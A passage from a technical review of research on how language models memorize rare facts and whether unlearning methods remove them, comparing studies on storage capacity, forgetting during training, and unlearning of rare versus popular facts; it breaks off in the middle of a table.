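Limited storage is one reason a model might fail to keep rare facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity by training models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on invented biographies. Each biography gives a birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer, all drawn at random, so the model can't work out one from another. A model with $P$ parameters that has learned $N$ biographies perfectly stores

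$$R = \frac{N \log_2 (N_0/N) + N \log_2 S_0}{P}$$

bits per parameter. Here $N_0$ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of details for one person. The details come to about 47.6 bits per person. With a million people, the names add about 7.3 bits each, which makes about 55 million bits in all. If the model makes mistakes, the formula subtracts an amount based on its loss.

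Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. The million biographies would therefore need roughly 27 million parameters at 1,000 appearances and 55 million at 100. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. If a large model fails to store one torque figure, limited total capacity is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

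Competition from other text is a bigger obstacle. Real training data mixes facts that appear at very different frequencies, so Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on a mixture. One-eighth of the tokens came from biographies that each appeared 100 times, and the rest was filler drawn from biographies of 100 million other people. The filler reduced the amount stored about the repeated biographies by up to a factor of 20. When those biographies appeared 1,000 times, the amount stored was only a factor of 1.3 lower than with 100 appearances and no filler. Filler that repeated the same 1,000 people did not reduce the amount stored.

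The sewing-machine manual would count as filler, like Allen-Zhu and Li's example of the serial number of a random product. Their models learned almost nothing about the people in the filler, but this is weak evidence about facts seen once, because most of those people never appeared in training. The text around a fact also mattered. Starting each repeated biography with a special marker, similar to a website's name at the top of a page, reduced the twentyfold loss to about twofold.

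Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter, using random strings of tokens. They measured memorization by comparing the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. If the trained model gives an example probability $p$ and the reference gives it probability $q$, the amount memorized is

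$$\log_2 \frac{\max(p, q)}{q}.$$

Suppose the reference gives the correct torque a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the trained model gives it 1 in 2. The trained model has then memorized about 9 bits. For "Paris", both probabilities would be close to 1, so the measured amount would be close to zero, however firmly the model has stored the fact.

Morris and colleagues repeated the measurement on ordinary text, using 64-token passages with duplicates removed. Once the text exceeded what a model could hold, the model memorized less of each passage and became better at predicting new text. With enough text, it completed training passages verbatim no more often than passages it had never seen, so this test detected no trace of the average passage.

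Memorization varies widely between passages, which averages don't show. When a model with 20 million parameters was trained on more text than it could memorize, it typically memorized the passages with the rarest words the most. Seventeen of the twenty most memorized passages contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, although the collection was mostly English. The model could reproduce one line of Japanese in full from its first token.

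This supports the idea that unusual text leaves an individual trace, but a line of Japanese among English documents differs from a rare fact in ordinary words. Few other passages start with the same characters as the Japanese line, so the model has learned few alternatives to the stored continuation. The sentence about the needle clamp resembles thousands of others about screws and torques, and the model has to store which number belongs to which machine.

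### Recall with and without one document

A model is more likely to recall a fact it has seen many times, but when it does recall a rare fact, that recall depends more on a single document. Distinguishing these two effects resolves the conflict with the theory. The invented probabilities below illustrate both effects for a fact that appears in 1, 10 or 10,000 documents.

| Documents stating the fact | Chance of recall with all of them | Chance with one removed | Share of recall that depends on that one | Chance with all removed |
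|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 95% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 6% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 | about 0% | 0.10 |

A language model usually fails to recall a fact that appears in only one training document. When it does recall the fact, it almost always learned it from that document. If a fact appears in 10,000 documents, no single one matters, and the model can sometimes infer the fact from related text even after all 10,000 are removed.

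In the table, the memorization score is the second column minus the third, and it falls from 0.19 to 0.03 to about zero as frequency rises. Removing every matching document, as Kandpal and colleagues did, causes a drop in recall that grows with frequency, from 0.19 to 0.49 to 0.89. Both results can hold for the same model.

A recall of 0.20 across 100 facts that the model saw once may also mean that it reliably recalls 20 of them and none of the other 80. Those 20 would have high memorization scores, and the rest would have scores near zero.

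*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) measured memorization of real documents in 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each trained on a random quarter of some 2 million documents. A document's memorization score is the share of its tokens that models predict correctly after training on it, minus the share for models trained without it. Among about 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate, the score tended to fall as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39.

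Part of this correlation follows from the design. If an article has nine near-copies, a model trained without the article has only about a 7.5 percent chance ($0.75^9$) of having seen none of them. But this is the same effect as in the table.

The hardest texts also had low scores, because even the models that trained on them predicted them badly. Scores were highest for texts of intermediate difficulty, which a model could learn but couldn't predict from other documents. Each model went through its documents 60 times, and scores kept rising with more passes, so they should be lower for a model trained on most documents only once or a few times.

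A memorization score for a whole document can hide a hazardous fact that the model has retained, because the score averages over all the tokens. If a page of 500 tokens contains a torque figure that takes up three, and those three are all the model learned from the page, the page scores 0.006. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues found that notices about stock options, which repeat a template with different companies and prices, scored only about 0.04, while one announcement in capital letters scored 0.65.

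### How facts fade during training

A model can also learn a rare fact and lose it before training ends. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models, inserting the same texts only during a particular quarter or half of training. Versions saved during training showed that a model could memorize the texts and then lose them when they stopped appearing. Texts inserted only in the first quarter were no longer memorized by the end of training. Texts inserted only in the last quarter were memorized more strongly than the same texts spread evenly over the whole run.

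Models are more likely to forget rare facts, even if they forget all facts at the same rate, because more training tends to follow a rare fact's last appearance. If a fact appears $k$ times at random points in training, on average a fraction $1/(k+1)$ of the training comes after its last appearance. That is half of the training for a fact that appears once, 9 percent for one that appears ten times, and 0.01 percent for one that appears 10,000 times. In a run of 100 billion tokens, that averages 50 billion tokens for the fact that appears once and about 10 million for the one that appears 10,000 times.

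These experiments don't show whether a rare fact also fades faster after its last appearance. They do suggest that early repetition gives little lasting protection against forgetting, since Wei and colleagues inserted some of the texts as many as 256 times. A common fact probably survives largely because later documents keep restating it. By the same reasoning, a manual that appears once near the end of training could be remembered better than one that appears several times near the beginning.

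Model size also affects how much a model forgets. According to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier research, larger models memorize examples after fewer exposures and forget less. After a single exposure, their memory of an example therefore settles at a higher level than a small model's.

"Forgetting" in these studies means doing worse on a behavioral test. Wei and colleagues describe their tests as giving a lower bound on what a model has memorized. A fact that no longer appears in the model's answers might still return quickly with further training, and only a recovery test could show whether it does.

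### Larger models and rarer facts

Larger models learn rarer facts. Wei and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter model memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter one at every number of copies, and that its memorization became measurable after fewer copies. Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents rose steadily with the logarithm of the model's size.

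Extending that line, they estimated that a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match human accuracy on such questions. That is over five million times the size of the largest model they tested, so the estimate is a poor guide to what later models can do. Human accuracy is also the wrong threshold for safety, because a model that answers only a few rare questions correctly can still be dangerous if one of them is hazardous.

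Larger training sets make rare text harder to retain. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a commercial model, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as in Wei and colleagues' smaller runs. If only relative frequency mattered, the 16 copies that made a biography almost fully recoverable would correspond to 2,400 copies in a training set of that size. A frontier model's additional parameters could offset this, but none of these experiments measured the net effect at that scale. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude in their review of the field, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that scaling has improved average performance but models still fail on infrequent knowledge.

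A frontier model probably knows some of the hazardous details that appeared only a few times in its training data and lacks many others, and developers can't tell which from frequency alone. They need to test for each detail before unlearning, using several prompts, including long ones that supply the surrounding text. Otherwise they may credit the method with removing facts that the model never had. A model that knows 20 of 100 rare details before unlearning and 10 afterward has kept half of what it knew, even though its final score of 10 percent looks good.

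## Unlearning experiments that sort examples by how strongly they are memorized

The memorization score measures how much a correct deletion must change a model, but not whether an unlearning method can make that change. Zhao and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by unlearning weakly and strongly memorized images separately. Their study is the main experimental support for the idea that memorized examples are harder to unlearn, though only in one sense of "harder".

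### The tug-of-war experiment

Zhao and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a larger network on CIFAR-100. Each training set had 45,000 images. They computed a memorization score for every image and made three forget sets of 3,000 images each, one with the lowest scores, one with scores nearest 0.5 and one with the highest scores. For each forget set, they trained a new network on the other 42,000 images as the retrained reference, then applied a range of unlearning methods to the original network.

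The methods included gradient ascent and gradient difference. Fine-tuning, a simpler method, continues ordinary training on the retain set alone, on the assumption that the network will forget examples it is no longer trained on. Relabeling methods train the network to give the forget images random labels, most of which are wrong. One of these, SalUn, changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set.

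A method can fail by forgetting too little, by forgetting too much or by damaging the rest of the network, so Zhao and colleagues combined these failures in a "tug-of-war" score:

$$\text{ToW} = (1 - d_F)(1 - d_R)(1 - d_T).$$

Here $d_F$, $d_R$ and $d_T$ are the absolute differences in accuracy between the unlearned network and the retrained reference on the forget set, the retain set and new test images. The score is 1 when the two networks have equal accuracy on all three sets.

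When fine-tuning was used to unlearn the most memorized CIFAR-10 images, the network still classified 45.8 percent of the forget images correctly, compared with 23.4 percent for the reference network. Their respective accuracies were 99.0 and 100 percent on the retain set, and 82.0 and 83.0 percent on test images. The score is therefore $(1 - 0.224)(1 - 0.010)(1 - 0.010) \approx 0.76$, and nearly all of the shortfall from 1 comes from forgetting too little.

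| Method | CIFAR-10: least memorized | Middle | Most memorized | CIFAR-100: least memorized | Middle | Most memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 | 0.983 | 0.516 | 0.026 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.768 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.938 | 0.738 | 0.325 | 0.680 | 0.564 | 0.270 |
| Gradient difference | 0.965 | 0.831 | 0.661 | 0.986 | 0.917 | 0.889 |
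| Random relabeling | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.877 | 0.770 | 0.548 | 0.409 |
| SalUn | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 | 0.964 | 0.564 | 0.538 |

Most methods scored lower on more strongly memorized examples. On CIFAR-10, however, the two relabeling methods scored highest on the most memorized images. Relabeling lowers accuracy sharply, which suits images that the reference mostly misclassifies. On the least memorized images, it causes overforgetting. After SalUn, the network classified 81.3 percent of them correctly, compared with 99.7 percent for the reference. But on CIFAR-100, relabeling scored worst on the most memorized images. SalUn forgot too little there and also damaged the rest of the network, lowering test accuracy to 62.1 percent, compared with 73.6 percent for the reference.

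The tug-of-war score compares average accuracies, so two networks could match on it while getting different images right. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured how often the unlearned network and the reference made different predictions on CIFAR-10. For gradient difference, the rate of disagreement rose from 4.3 percent with the least memorized forget set to 12.2 percent with the most memorized, consistent with its tug-of-war scores. For SalUn, it rose slightly, from 6.0 to 8.0 percent, even though its tug-of-war score improved. Relabeling's advantage on memorized images may therefore come more from matching the reference's average accuracy than from matching its individual predictions.

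### Further from the reference, but quicker to lose the answer

The reference model still labeled nearly all of the least memorized images correctly, so leaving the original model unchanged was nearly right for them, and on CIFAR-10 no unlearning method scored higher than that. On the most memorized images, the unchanged model scored very badly and every method improved on it. Gradient difference raised the CIFAR-100 score from 0.026 to 0.889.

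The methods made most of their progress on the memorized images but still finished further from the reference on those images, because they started much further away. This supports the hypothesis that memorized examples are harder to unlearn, if "harder" means that a larger gap to the reference remains.

If "harder" means that the answer persists, the same results suggest that the least memorized examples are harder to unlearn. After gradient difference on CIFAR-100, the network got only 5.6 percent of the most memorized images right, compared with 99.6 percent of the least memorized. This contrast is partly due to the design, because Zhao and colleagues chose each method's settings to get the best tug-of-war score, which rewards keeping accuracy high on well-predicted images. They didn't test how much effort it would take to lower it.

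A later experiment in the same study offers better evidence. Zhao and colleagues used SalUn to unlearn three groups of images one after another, starting with the least memorized. Accuracy on that group fell at first but rose again while SalUn was unlearning the other two, even though the first group was no longer in the training data. The remaining images were enough to teach the network the same pattern again. A widely documented fact could plausibly return in the same way when a developer continues training on ordinary text.

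### Entanglement

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether unlearning is harder when the forget and retain sets overlap in the network's internal representations, which they call entanglement. Erasing one set might then erase part of the other.

They took the list of numbers that the network computes for each image just before its final layer, $\phi_i$, and calculated

$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\|\phi_i - \mu_R\|^2 + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j \in F}\|\phi_j - \mu_F\|^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\|\mu_R - \mu\|^2 + \|\mu_F - \mu\|^2\right)},$$

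where $\mu_R$, $\mu_F$ and $\mu$ are the average representations of the retain set, the forget set and all the images together. The numerator is the spread within each set, and the denominator measures how far apart their centers are. Two widely spread sets with nearly the same center get a high score.

To vary entanglement, Zhao and colleagues sorted images by their distance from the overall center $\mu$ and made forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of the list. On CIFAR-10, the three sets had entanglement scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every method did worse on the most entangled set than on the least entangled one. Fine-tuning's score fell only from 0.952 to 0.908, but random relabeling's fell from 0.767 to 0.443.

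They suggest that relabeling does poorly because a wrong label taught for one image spreads to its neighbors in the retain set. SalUn's results on CIFAR-10 don't fit this explanation. With the most entangled forget set, SalUn still classified 99.97 percent of the retain set correctly. Its score fell because it overforgot, getting 40.7 percent of the forget set right compared with 77.3 percent for the reference.

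The comparison also confounds entanglement with memorization. In the CIFAR-10 sets, the average memorization score rose with entanglement, from 0.08 to 0.13 to 0.39. Even the score for leaving the network unaltered fell from 0.944 to 0.759, and collateral damage from unlearning can't explain that drop. At least some of the apparent effect of entanglement is therefore due to memorization.

The memorization results are less open to the reverse objection, that entanglement caused the trend in the tug-of-war scores. Of the three CIFAR-10 forget sets sorted by memorization, the most memorized had the lowest entanglement score, about 14,700, compared with 21,100 for the least memorized and 32,800 for the middle set. If entanglement had caused the trend, the most memorized images should have been the easiest to unlearn.

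### Splitting the forget set

A real deletion request will usually contain both common and unusual examples, and a method that suits one may harm the other. Zhao and colleagues proposed dividing the forget set by memorization score and unlearning each part in turn. They tested this on a forget set with 1,000 images from each level of memorization.

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning scored 0.849 when it unlearned all 3,000 images together and 0.937 when it unlearned them in three groups, from least to most memorized. With three random groups, the score fell to 0.712, so working in stages didn't help by itself. Ordering the groups by memorization also raised SalUn's score from 0.731 to 0.887, largely because the later stages reversed its overforgetting of the least memorized images.

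The full version also chooses a method for each part. On CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues left the least memorized images alone, used fine-tuning for the middle ones and SalUn for the most memorized, and scored 0.965. On CIFAR-100, gradient difference worked best for all three parts, so the full version applied it in stages. This scored 0.921, versus 0.861 for gradient difference in a single run.

These are best-case figures, because Zhao and colleagues adjusted the settings at every stage until the network's accuracy matched the reference. A developer without the computing power to train a reference would have to guess the settings. Memorization scores also take a lot of computation, but the network's average confidence in the correct label over the course of training is a usable substitute. Its rank correlation with the memorization score was −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100, and computing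 it took 17 and 8 percent as long, respectively, as retraining the network once.

Leaving the least memorized part alone makes sense for a privacy request, where the goal is to match the reference. For hazardous knowledge, the model would still be able to state every dangerous fact it could learn from other documents.

### Later experiments on images

Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100 and the much larger ImageNet, with forget sets of about 5 percent of the training images. With gradient difference, more strongly memorized images were harder to unlearn on both datasets. On ImageNet, the scores were 0.79 for the most memorized images, 0.84 for the middle set and 0.89 for the least memorized. SalUn's scores on ImageNet differed much more, rising from 0.45 for the most memorized images to 0.95 for the least. But on CIFAR-100,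 SalUn and random relabeling did best on the middle set.

These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues, because Tang and Khanna used the plain difference in accuracy instead of the absolute difference. A network that does worse than the reference on the forget set therefore gains points instead of losing them. This version is closer to measuring whether answers persist, but it still subtracts the reference's accuracy.

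Tang and Khanna mainly study sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights where small changes hardly raise the loss. It normally reduces the memorization of noisy examples, but they prove, for a simple two-layer network, that this benefit disappears on the forget set when the network is unlearning by gradient difference. Their own method, Sharp MinMax, reserves some of the network's weights for the forget set and deliberately overfits them to the unlearning task, while the other weights continue to learn the retain set. On ImageNet, this raised the score for the most memorized images from 0.79 to 0.87 and for the least memorized only from 0.89 to 0.90. A better method can thus remove much of the gap between the two groups, so memorized images are hard to unlearn partly because of weaknesses in particular algorithms.

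*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Zhao and colleagues in a theoretical setting. It proves that, for a two-layer network trained on data with adjustable noise, more memorization widens the range of conditions in which unlearning is stable and so makes forgetting easier. Both results could be correct, because this one compares networks that memorize more with networks that generalize more, while Zhao and colleagues compared examples within one network.

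### Random strings and ordinary sentences

Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing the unlearning of arbitrary details in language models, in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*. They trained a translation model with 220 million parameters on pairs of German and English sentences. They added random strings of ten letters and digits to the training data, along with extra ordinary sentence pairs, in sets of 512 that appeared once, 10 times or 100 times. They trained a second model without these additions as a reference.

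They then unlearned one set at a time by gradient ascent and tracked translation quality and exposure. Exposure compares how unlikely the forget examples are under the unlearned model and under the reference model, using unseen text of the same kind as a baseline. It is zero when the two models agree and negative after overforgetting.

One pass over the forget set reduced the exposure of the ordinary sentences to its minimum, but translation quality also dropped quickly. After the same pass, the random strings were still about half as surprising to the model as unseen ones, and translation quality had dropped much less. Random strings therefore took more steps to unlearn, but removing them did less damage to translation.

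Baluta and colleagues traced the damage to similar examples. When they unlearned a set of ordinary sentences, the model also partly forgot similar sentences from its training data, but its predictions on similar sentences outside that data hardly changed. A random string resembles few other training examples. They used gradient ascent without training on the retain set, and they suggest that such training may be necessary to prevent the damage.

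It is less clear whether the more memorized ordinary sentences were harder to unlearn. Baluta and colleagues grouped these sentences by how surprising they were to the reference model, and found a slightly better trade-off between forgetting and translation quality for the more surprising ones. Among sentences repeated 100 times, the surprising ones were also the most memorized, so the more memorized sentences were slightly easier to unlearn. However, the researchers introduce their experiments by stating the opposite, that unlearning more memorized or more difficult examples does more damage. Because the effect is small and their account is inconsistent, this is weak evidence either way.

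The sewing-machine torque resembles both kinds of text. The number 1.7 is as arbitrary as a random string, but the sentence around it is ordinary and similar to many others. Gradient ascent on the whole sentence could damage what the model knows about other screws before it removes the number.

### Memorized sequences that survive a passing average

In *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024) studied text that language models can recite. They scored each sequence by the share of its tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. A GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters scores about 33 percent on text outside its training data, so earlier work treated unlearning as successful once the average score over the forget set fell to that level.

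They applied gradient ascent to 32 easily extracted sequences of 200 tokens each until their average score met this threshold. Five still scored above 60 percent, and eight had fallen below 10 percent. The average looked like that of unseen text because sequences that had been forgotten too thoroughly offset those still largely memorized.

Their remedy, selective gradient ascent, works only on the sequences still above a chosen limit and updates the list after every pass. If none is above the limit but the average is still too high, it continues with the most memorized ones. In tests with 16 sequences on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, ordinary gradient ascent left an average of 4.6 sequences above 60 percent or below 15 percent, while the selective version left 1.0. On the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7.0 and 0.8. On the smallest model, which has 125 million parameters,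 both versions destroyed about 80 percent of its ability to generate dialogue.

Bărbulescu and Triantafillou show that one unlearning procedure can affect similar-looking sequences very differently. For a forget set of hazardous details, the five sequences that survived unlearning would matter more than the average. The study doesn't establish whether more memorized text is harder to unlearn, because all its sequences were highly memorized from the start and weren't compared with less memorized ones. Its memorization score also differs from Feldman's, since it counts correctly predicted tokens even when any competent model could guess them.

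Both versions of gradient ascent use only the trained model and the forget set. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that this can be too little information to match retraining. Different training sets can produce the same model, but retraining after the same deletion can then give very different results. A model built to support unlearning from this information alone may have to store more about its training data than an ordinary model does.

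### Difficulty scores based on a model's internal pathways

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, looked for the source of difficulty inside the model. A circuit, in their sense, is the set of connections between a model's components that contribute most to its answer on a given input. They first ran an unlearning procedure several times to find examples that it consistently removed and examples that consistently survived, and extracted a typical circuit for each group. An example's difficulty score is

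$$\text{CUD} = \frac{1 - s_E}{(1 - s_E) + (1 - s_H)},$$

where $s_E$ and $s_H$ measure how similar its circuit is to the easy and hard ones. An example with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 scores $0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2$, which marks it as fairly easy.

Cheng and colleagues tested the score on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They measured how little the model's answers overlapped with the original ones after unlearning, with 100 meaning no overlap. Averaged over four methods, the standard forget set scored 57.8. A forget set chosen to be hard scored 14.1 points lower, and one chosen to be easy scored 3.3 points higher. The hard examples relied more on connections in later layers, and the easy ones on connections in earlier layers.

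The paper describes the hard examples as highly memorized, but by its definition that means the model's loss on them stays low after unlearning, which is the same as saying that unlearning failed. The experiment therefore can't show whether examples memorized in Feldman's sense are harder to unlearn. It does suggest that memorization isn't the whole explanation. The authors described in TOFU are fictional, so a model could infer few of the details about them from other text, and most of those details should have high memorization scores, yet they still varied widely in how hard they were to unlearn.

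Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure that variation. Cheng and colleagues compared their score with Memory Removal Difficulty, an earlier measure that rates an example as hard to unlearn if small changes to the model's weights barely affect the example's probability. The two measures had a correlation of −0.27 across the TOFU examples, so a developer who used each to find the hardest facts to unlearn in a forget set would get two largely different lists.

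## Unlearning experiments that compare rare and popular facts

The most direct way to test whether rare facts are harder for language models to unlearn is to unlearn rare and popular facts separately and see which answers persist. In most such experiments, popular answers persist longer, although image classifiers that unlearn strongly memorized examples usually end up further from a model retrained without those examples. But the results vary more than the studies' summaries suggest, and in one of the main studies the researchers taught the model most of its rare facts just before removing them.

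### Biographies repeated ten times as often

Krishnan and colleagues controlled frequency directly. They trained four GPT-2 models, with 20 million to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies with random details, made in much the same way as those of Allen-Zhu and Li. One-sixth of the people formed a frequent group, whose biographies appeared ten times as often as the others, in varied wording, and another sixth formed an infrequent group. To teach the models to answer questions about the biographies, they also trained them on questions and answers about half of the people, none of them in either group.

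By the end of training, before unlearning, the models scored about 80 percent on questions about either group, which makes the comparison unusually fair.

The researchers then unlearned one kind of detail, such as employers, for one group at a time. They used only questions and answers to unlearn it, so they could check whether the model could still produce the detail in another form. One test asked the question, and the other gave the model the beginning of a biography to complete. They scored both with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that the model's answer shares, in the same order, with the correct one. The recall version divides the length of that series by the length of the correct answer, so "Thomas Welch" scores two-thirds if the correct answer is "Thomas Bramwell Welch".

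Unlearning employers in the smallest model reduced the question score to well below 20 percent for both groups, but on the biography test the model kept about 20 points more for the frequent group. Someone who only asked questions would have concluded that the model had forgotten both groups equally.

Each employer was drawn at random from a list of Fortune 500 companies, so it can't be inferred from other facts. A reference model retrained without these biographies would have to guess the employer for both groups, so the extra 20 points also mean a larger gap to the reference. For these biographies, frequent facts were harder to unlearn in both senses.

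The difference between the groups held at every model size and also appeared with SimNPO. Larger models lost more of their ability to answer the targeted questions but kept more of the biographies, so the question test was more misleading for larger models.

Refusal training was the exception, with biography completion never falling below 98 percent for either group. Krishnan and colleagues think the models simply memorized the reply "I don't know", which the models had never seen before. The method removed almost nothing from either group, so this result doesn't show that frequency is unimportant.

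Training made 100 passes through the data, so even the infrequent biographies each appeared roughly 100 times or more. The experiment therefore compares facts repeated many times with facts repeated ten times more often. It doesn't test facts that appear only once in training, as a torque figure might.

### Facts counted in a real training collection

For real facts, Krishnan and colleagues used OLMo-7B and the facts' counts in the Dolma collection. They tested capitals, book authors and a mixed set of trivia questions. In each set, the median count for the frequent group was more than 100 times that for the infrequent group. For the trivia questions, the medians were 185,913 and 226.

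They unlearned one of the two groups while continuing to train the model on facts with intermediate counts. Afterward they asked the model reworded questions. They also showed it each question with its correct answer and compared the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False".

For a similar loss of other abilities, the model kept more of its answers about frequent facts than about infrequent ones. Even when its answers about frequent facts disappeared, its true-or-false score for those facts stayed above 99 percent of its starting value. Both scores fell further for infrequent facts in every experiment.

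The true-or-false test shows only that the model still connects Beijing with China, not that it can name the capital. A retrained reference model would probably pass too, because other documents would still place the Chinese government in Beijing. The high score is therefore not evidence that unlearning left the model far from its reference. The test as described also uses only correct answers, so a model that tended to say "True" would do well. That tendency alone can't explain why infrequent facts scored lower.

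The measured collateral damage also depends on the test. Unlearning lowered the model's ability to answer general questions in its own words, sometimes considerably, but hardly changed its scores on tests where it only rated given answers. Unlearning runs ruined the model more often than they removed the facts cleanly, and the researchers had to search for settings that avoided this.

### Questions ranked by page views

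Borisiuk and colleagues built a larger test called UNLamb from 11,600 trivia questions, ranked by the Wikipedia page views of their subjects. They took rare forget sets from the bottom of the ranking and popular ones of equal size from the top, with each set containing 5, 10 or 15 percent of the questions (582, 1,160 or 1,750).

Before unlearning, the researchers fine-tuned each already trained model by training it further on all 11,600 questions. They did both the fine-tuning and the unlearning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

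The clearest evidence that popular facts are harder to unlearn comes from Gemma 7B with the 10 percent forget sets. Gradient ascent lowered the ROUGE-L recall score from 0.46 to 0.25 for rare facts, but only from 0.91 to 0.85 for popular ones. Gradient difference and NPO gave similar results. BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two answers, showed the same pattern, falling from 0.36 to 0.27 for rare facts and from 0.58 to 0.55 for popular ones.

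Two details weaken this result. Gemma had learned the rare facts only partly, so gradient ascent had less to remove. Removing them also lowered the score on facts the model was supposed to keep, from 0.50 to 0.40. That score stayed at 0.50 when gradient ascent targeted popular facts, probably because the method had changed so little.

The outcome on LLaMA-3.1 8B, which had learned nearly all the facts, depended on the method and the size of the forget set. The table gives ROUGE-L recall, which was at least 0.967 for every group before unlearning.

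| Method and forget set | Rare facts | Kept facts after removing rare ones | Popular facts | Kept facts after removing popular ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 5% | 0.905 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.988 |
| Gradient ascent, 10% | 0.633 | 0.867 | 0.191 | 0.409 |
| Gradient difference, 5% | 0.915 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Gradient difference, 10% | 0.852 | 0.978 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| NPO, 5% | 0.905 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.989 |
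| NPO, 10% | 0.763 | 0.936 | 0.411 | 0.831 |
| RMU, 5% | 0.781 | 0.777 | 0.962 | 0.890 |
| RMU, 10% | 0.726 | 0.622 | 0.882 | 0.596 |

With the smaller forget sets, every method lowered scores on the rare facts more than on the popular ones. With the 10 percent sets, gradient ascent and NPO lowered scores on the popular facts much more, while also damaging more of what the model was supposed to keep. Every run made two passes over the forget set, so larger sets also meant more training steps. With these two methods, the larger effect therefore shifted from rare to popular facts as unlearning became stronger.

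Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove and need more aggressive settings. Their tests of different learning rates, which set the size of each training step, don't support this for LLaMA. With the 15 percent forget sets and the lowest learning rate, gradient ascent cut the score on popular facts to 0.499, while the score on kept facts stayed at 0.842. It barely changed the score on rare facts, which was 0.941. The closest level of forgetting for rare facts came from gradient difference at the highest rate, which left scores of 0.454 on rare facts and only 0.728 on kept facts. At a similar level of forgetting, removing popular facts therefore did less damage to the kept facts.

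Comparing rare and popular facts at the same settings can be unfair, because those settings may unlearn one group lightly and the other heavily. With the 10 percent sets, NPO lowered the score on rare facts by 0.206 and the score on kept facts by 0.053. When it unlearned popular facts, the drops were 0.589 and 0.158. In both cases, the score on the targeted facts fell nearly four times as much as the score on the kept facts. A better design would unlearn each group at many strengths and compare the damage to kept facts at equal levels of forgetting.

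Most of the collateral damage was to similar trivia. When gradient ascent removed popular facts from the LLaMA model, its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 67.0 to 65.9 percent. The same fine-tuning had covered both the removed facts and the trivia meant to be kept, so unlearning may have undone much of that fine-tuning and left older knowledge mostly intact.

### Facts taught just before removal

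Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 0.536 on the popular facts in the 15 percent forget set and 0.051 on the rare ones. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.999 and 0.973. The model had therefore learned roughly half of the popular facts in its original training, but it learned nearly all the rare ones from five passes over a list of questions, just before the researchers tried to remove those facts.

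Borisiuk and colleagues describe UNLamb as a test of knowledge acquired naturally during training, but this is partly true of its popular facts and hardly true of its rare ones. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from how frequent the facts are or from how recently the model learned them.

The original model also provides a rough reference, since Yoon and colleagues accept a copy saved before training on the forget set as a stand-in. Fine-tuning raised the score for rare facts from about 0.05 to 0.97, and gradient ascent on the 10 percent set lowered it to 0.63, reversing only a little over a third of the increase. By this measure, the model forgot too little of the rare facts. The score for popular facts rose from about 0.54 to 1.00 and then fell to 0.19, well below where it started, so by the same measure the model forgot too much of them.

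This comparison is only approximate, because a proper reference would be a LLaMA model fine-tuned on all the other questions. That model might score higher than the original, since it would have learned what kind of answer the test expects. But the gap for rare facts is too large for a modest correction to close. The experiment therefore gives the hypothesis some support when judged by distance from the reference, even though it seems to contradict the hypothesis when judged by damage to other facts.

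Other researchers have raised the general problem for models that handle both images and text. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) argues that fine-tuning tends to add isolated facts, which an unlearning method can remove by reversing the fine-tuning. *PULSE* (2025) tests unlearning of fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge separately, using celebrities the model already recognized to test the pretrained knowledge.

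Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Unlearning*, compared the unlearning of rare and popular facts. Their benchmark, DUET, has 28,600 questions that LLaMA-3.1 8B could already answer, at least approximately, without extra training. They unlearned facts from the model as released, and from a copy fine-tuned on all the questions. Most of the experiments concern cities, with 482 facts in each forget set.

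The table gives ROUGE-L scores before and after unlearning with NPO, at the same learning rate throughout.

| Model | Rare facts | Popular facts | Kept facts when removing rare ones | Kept facts when removing popular ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
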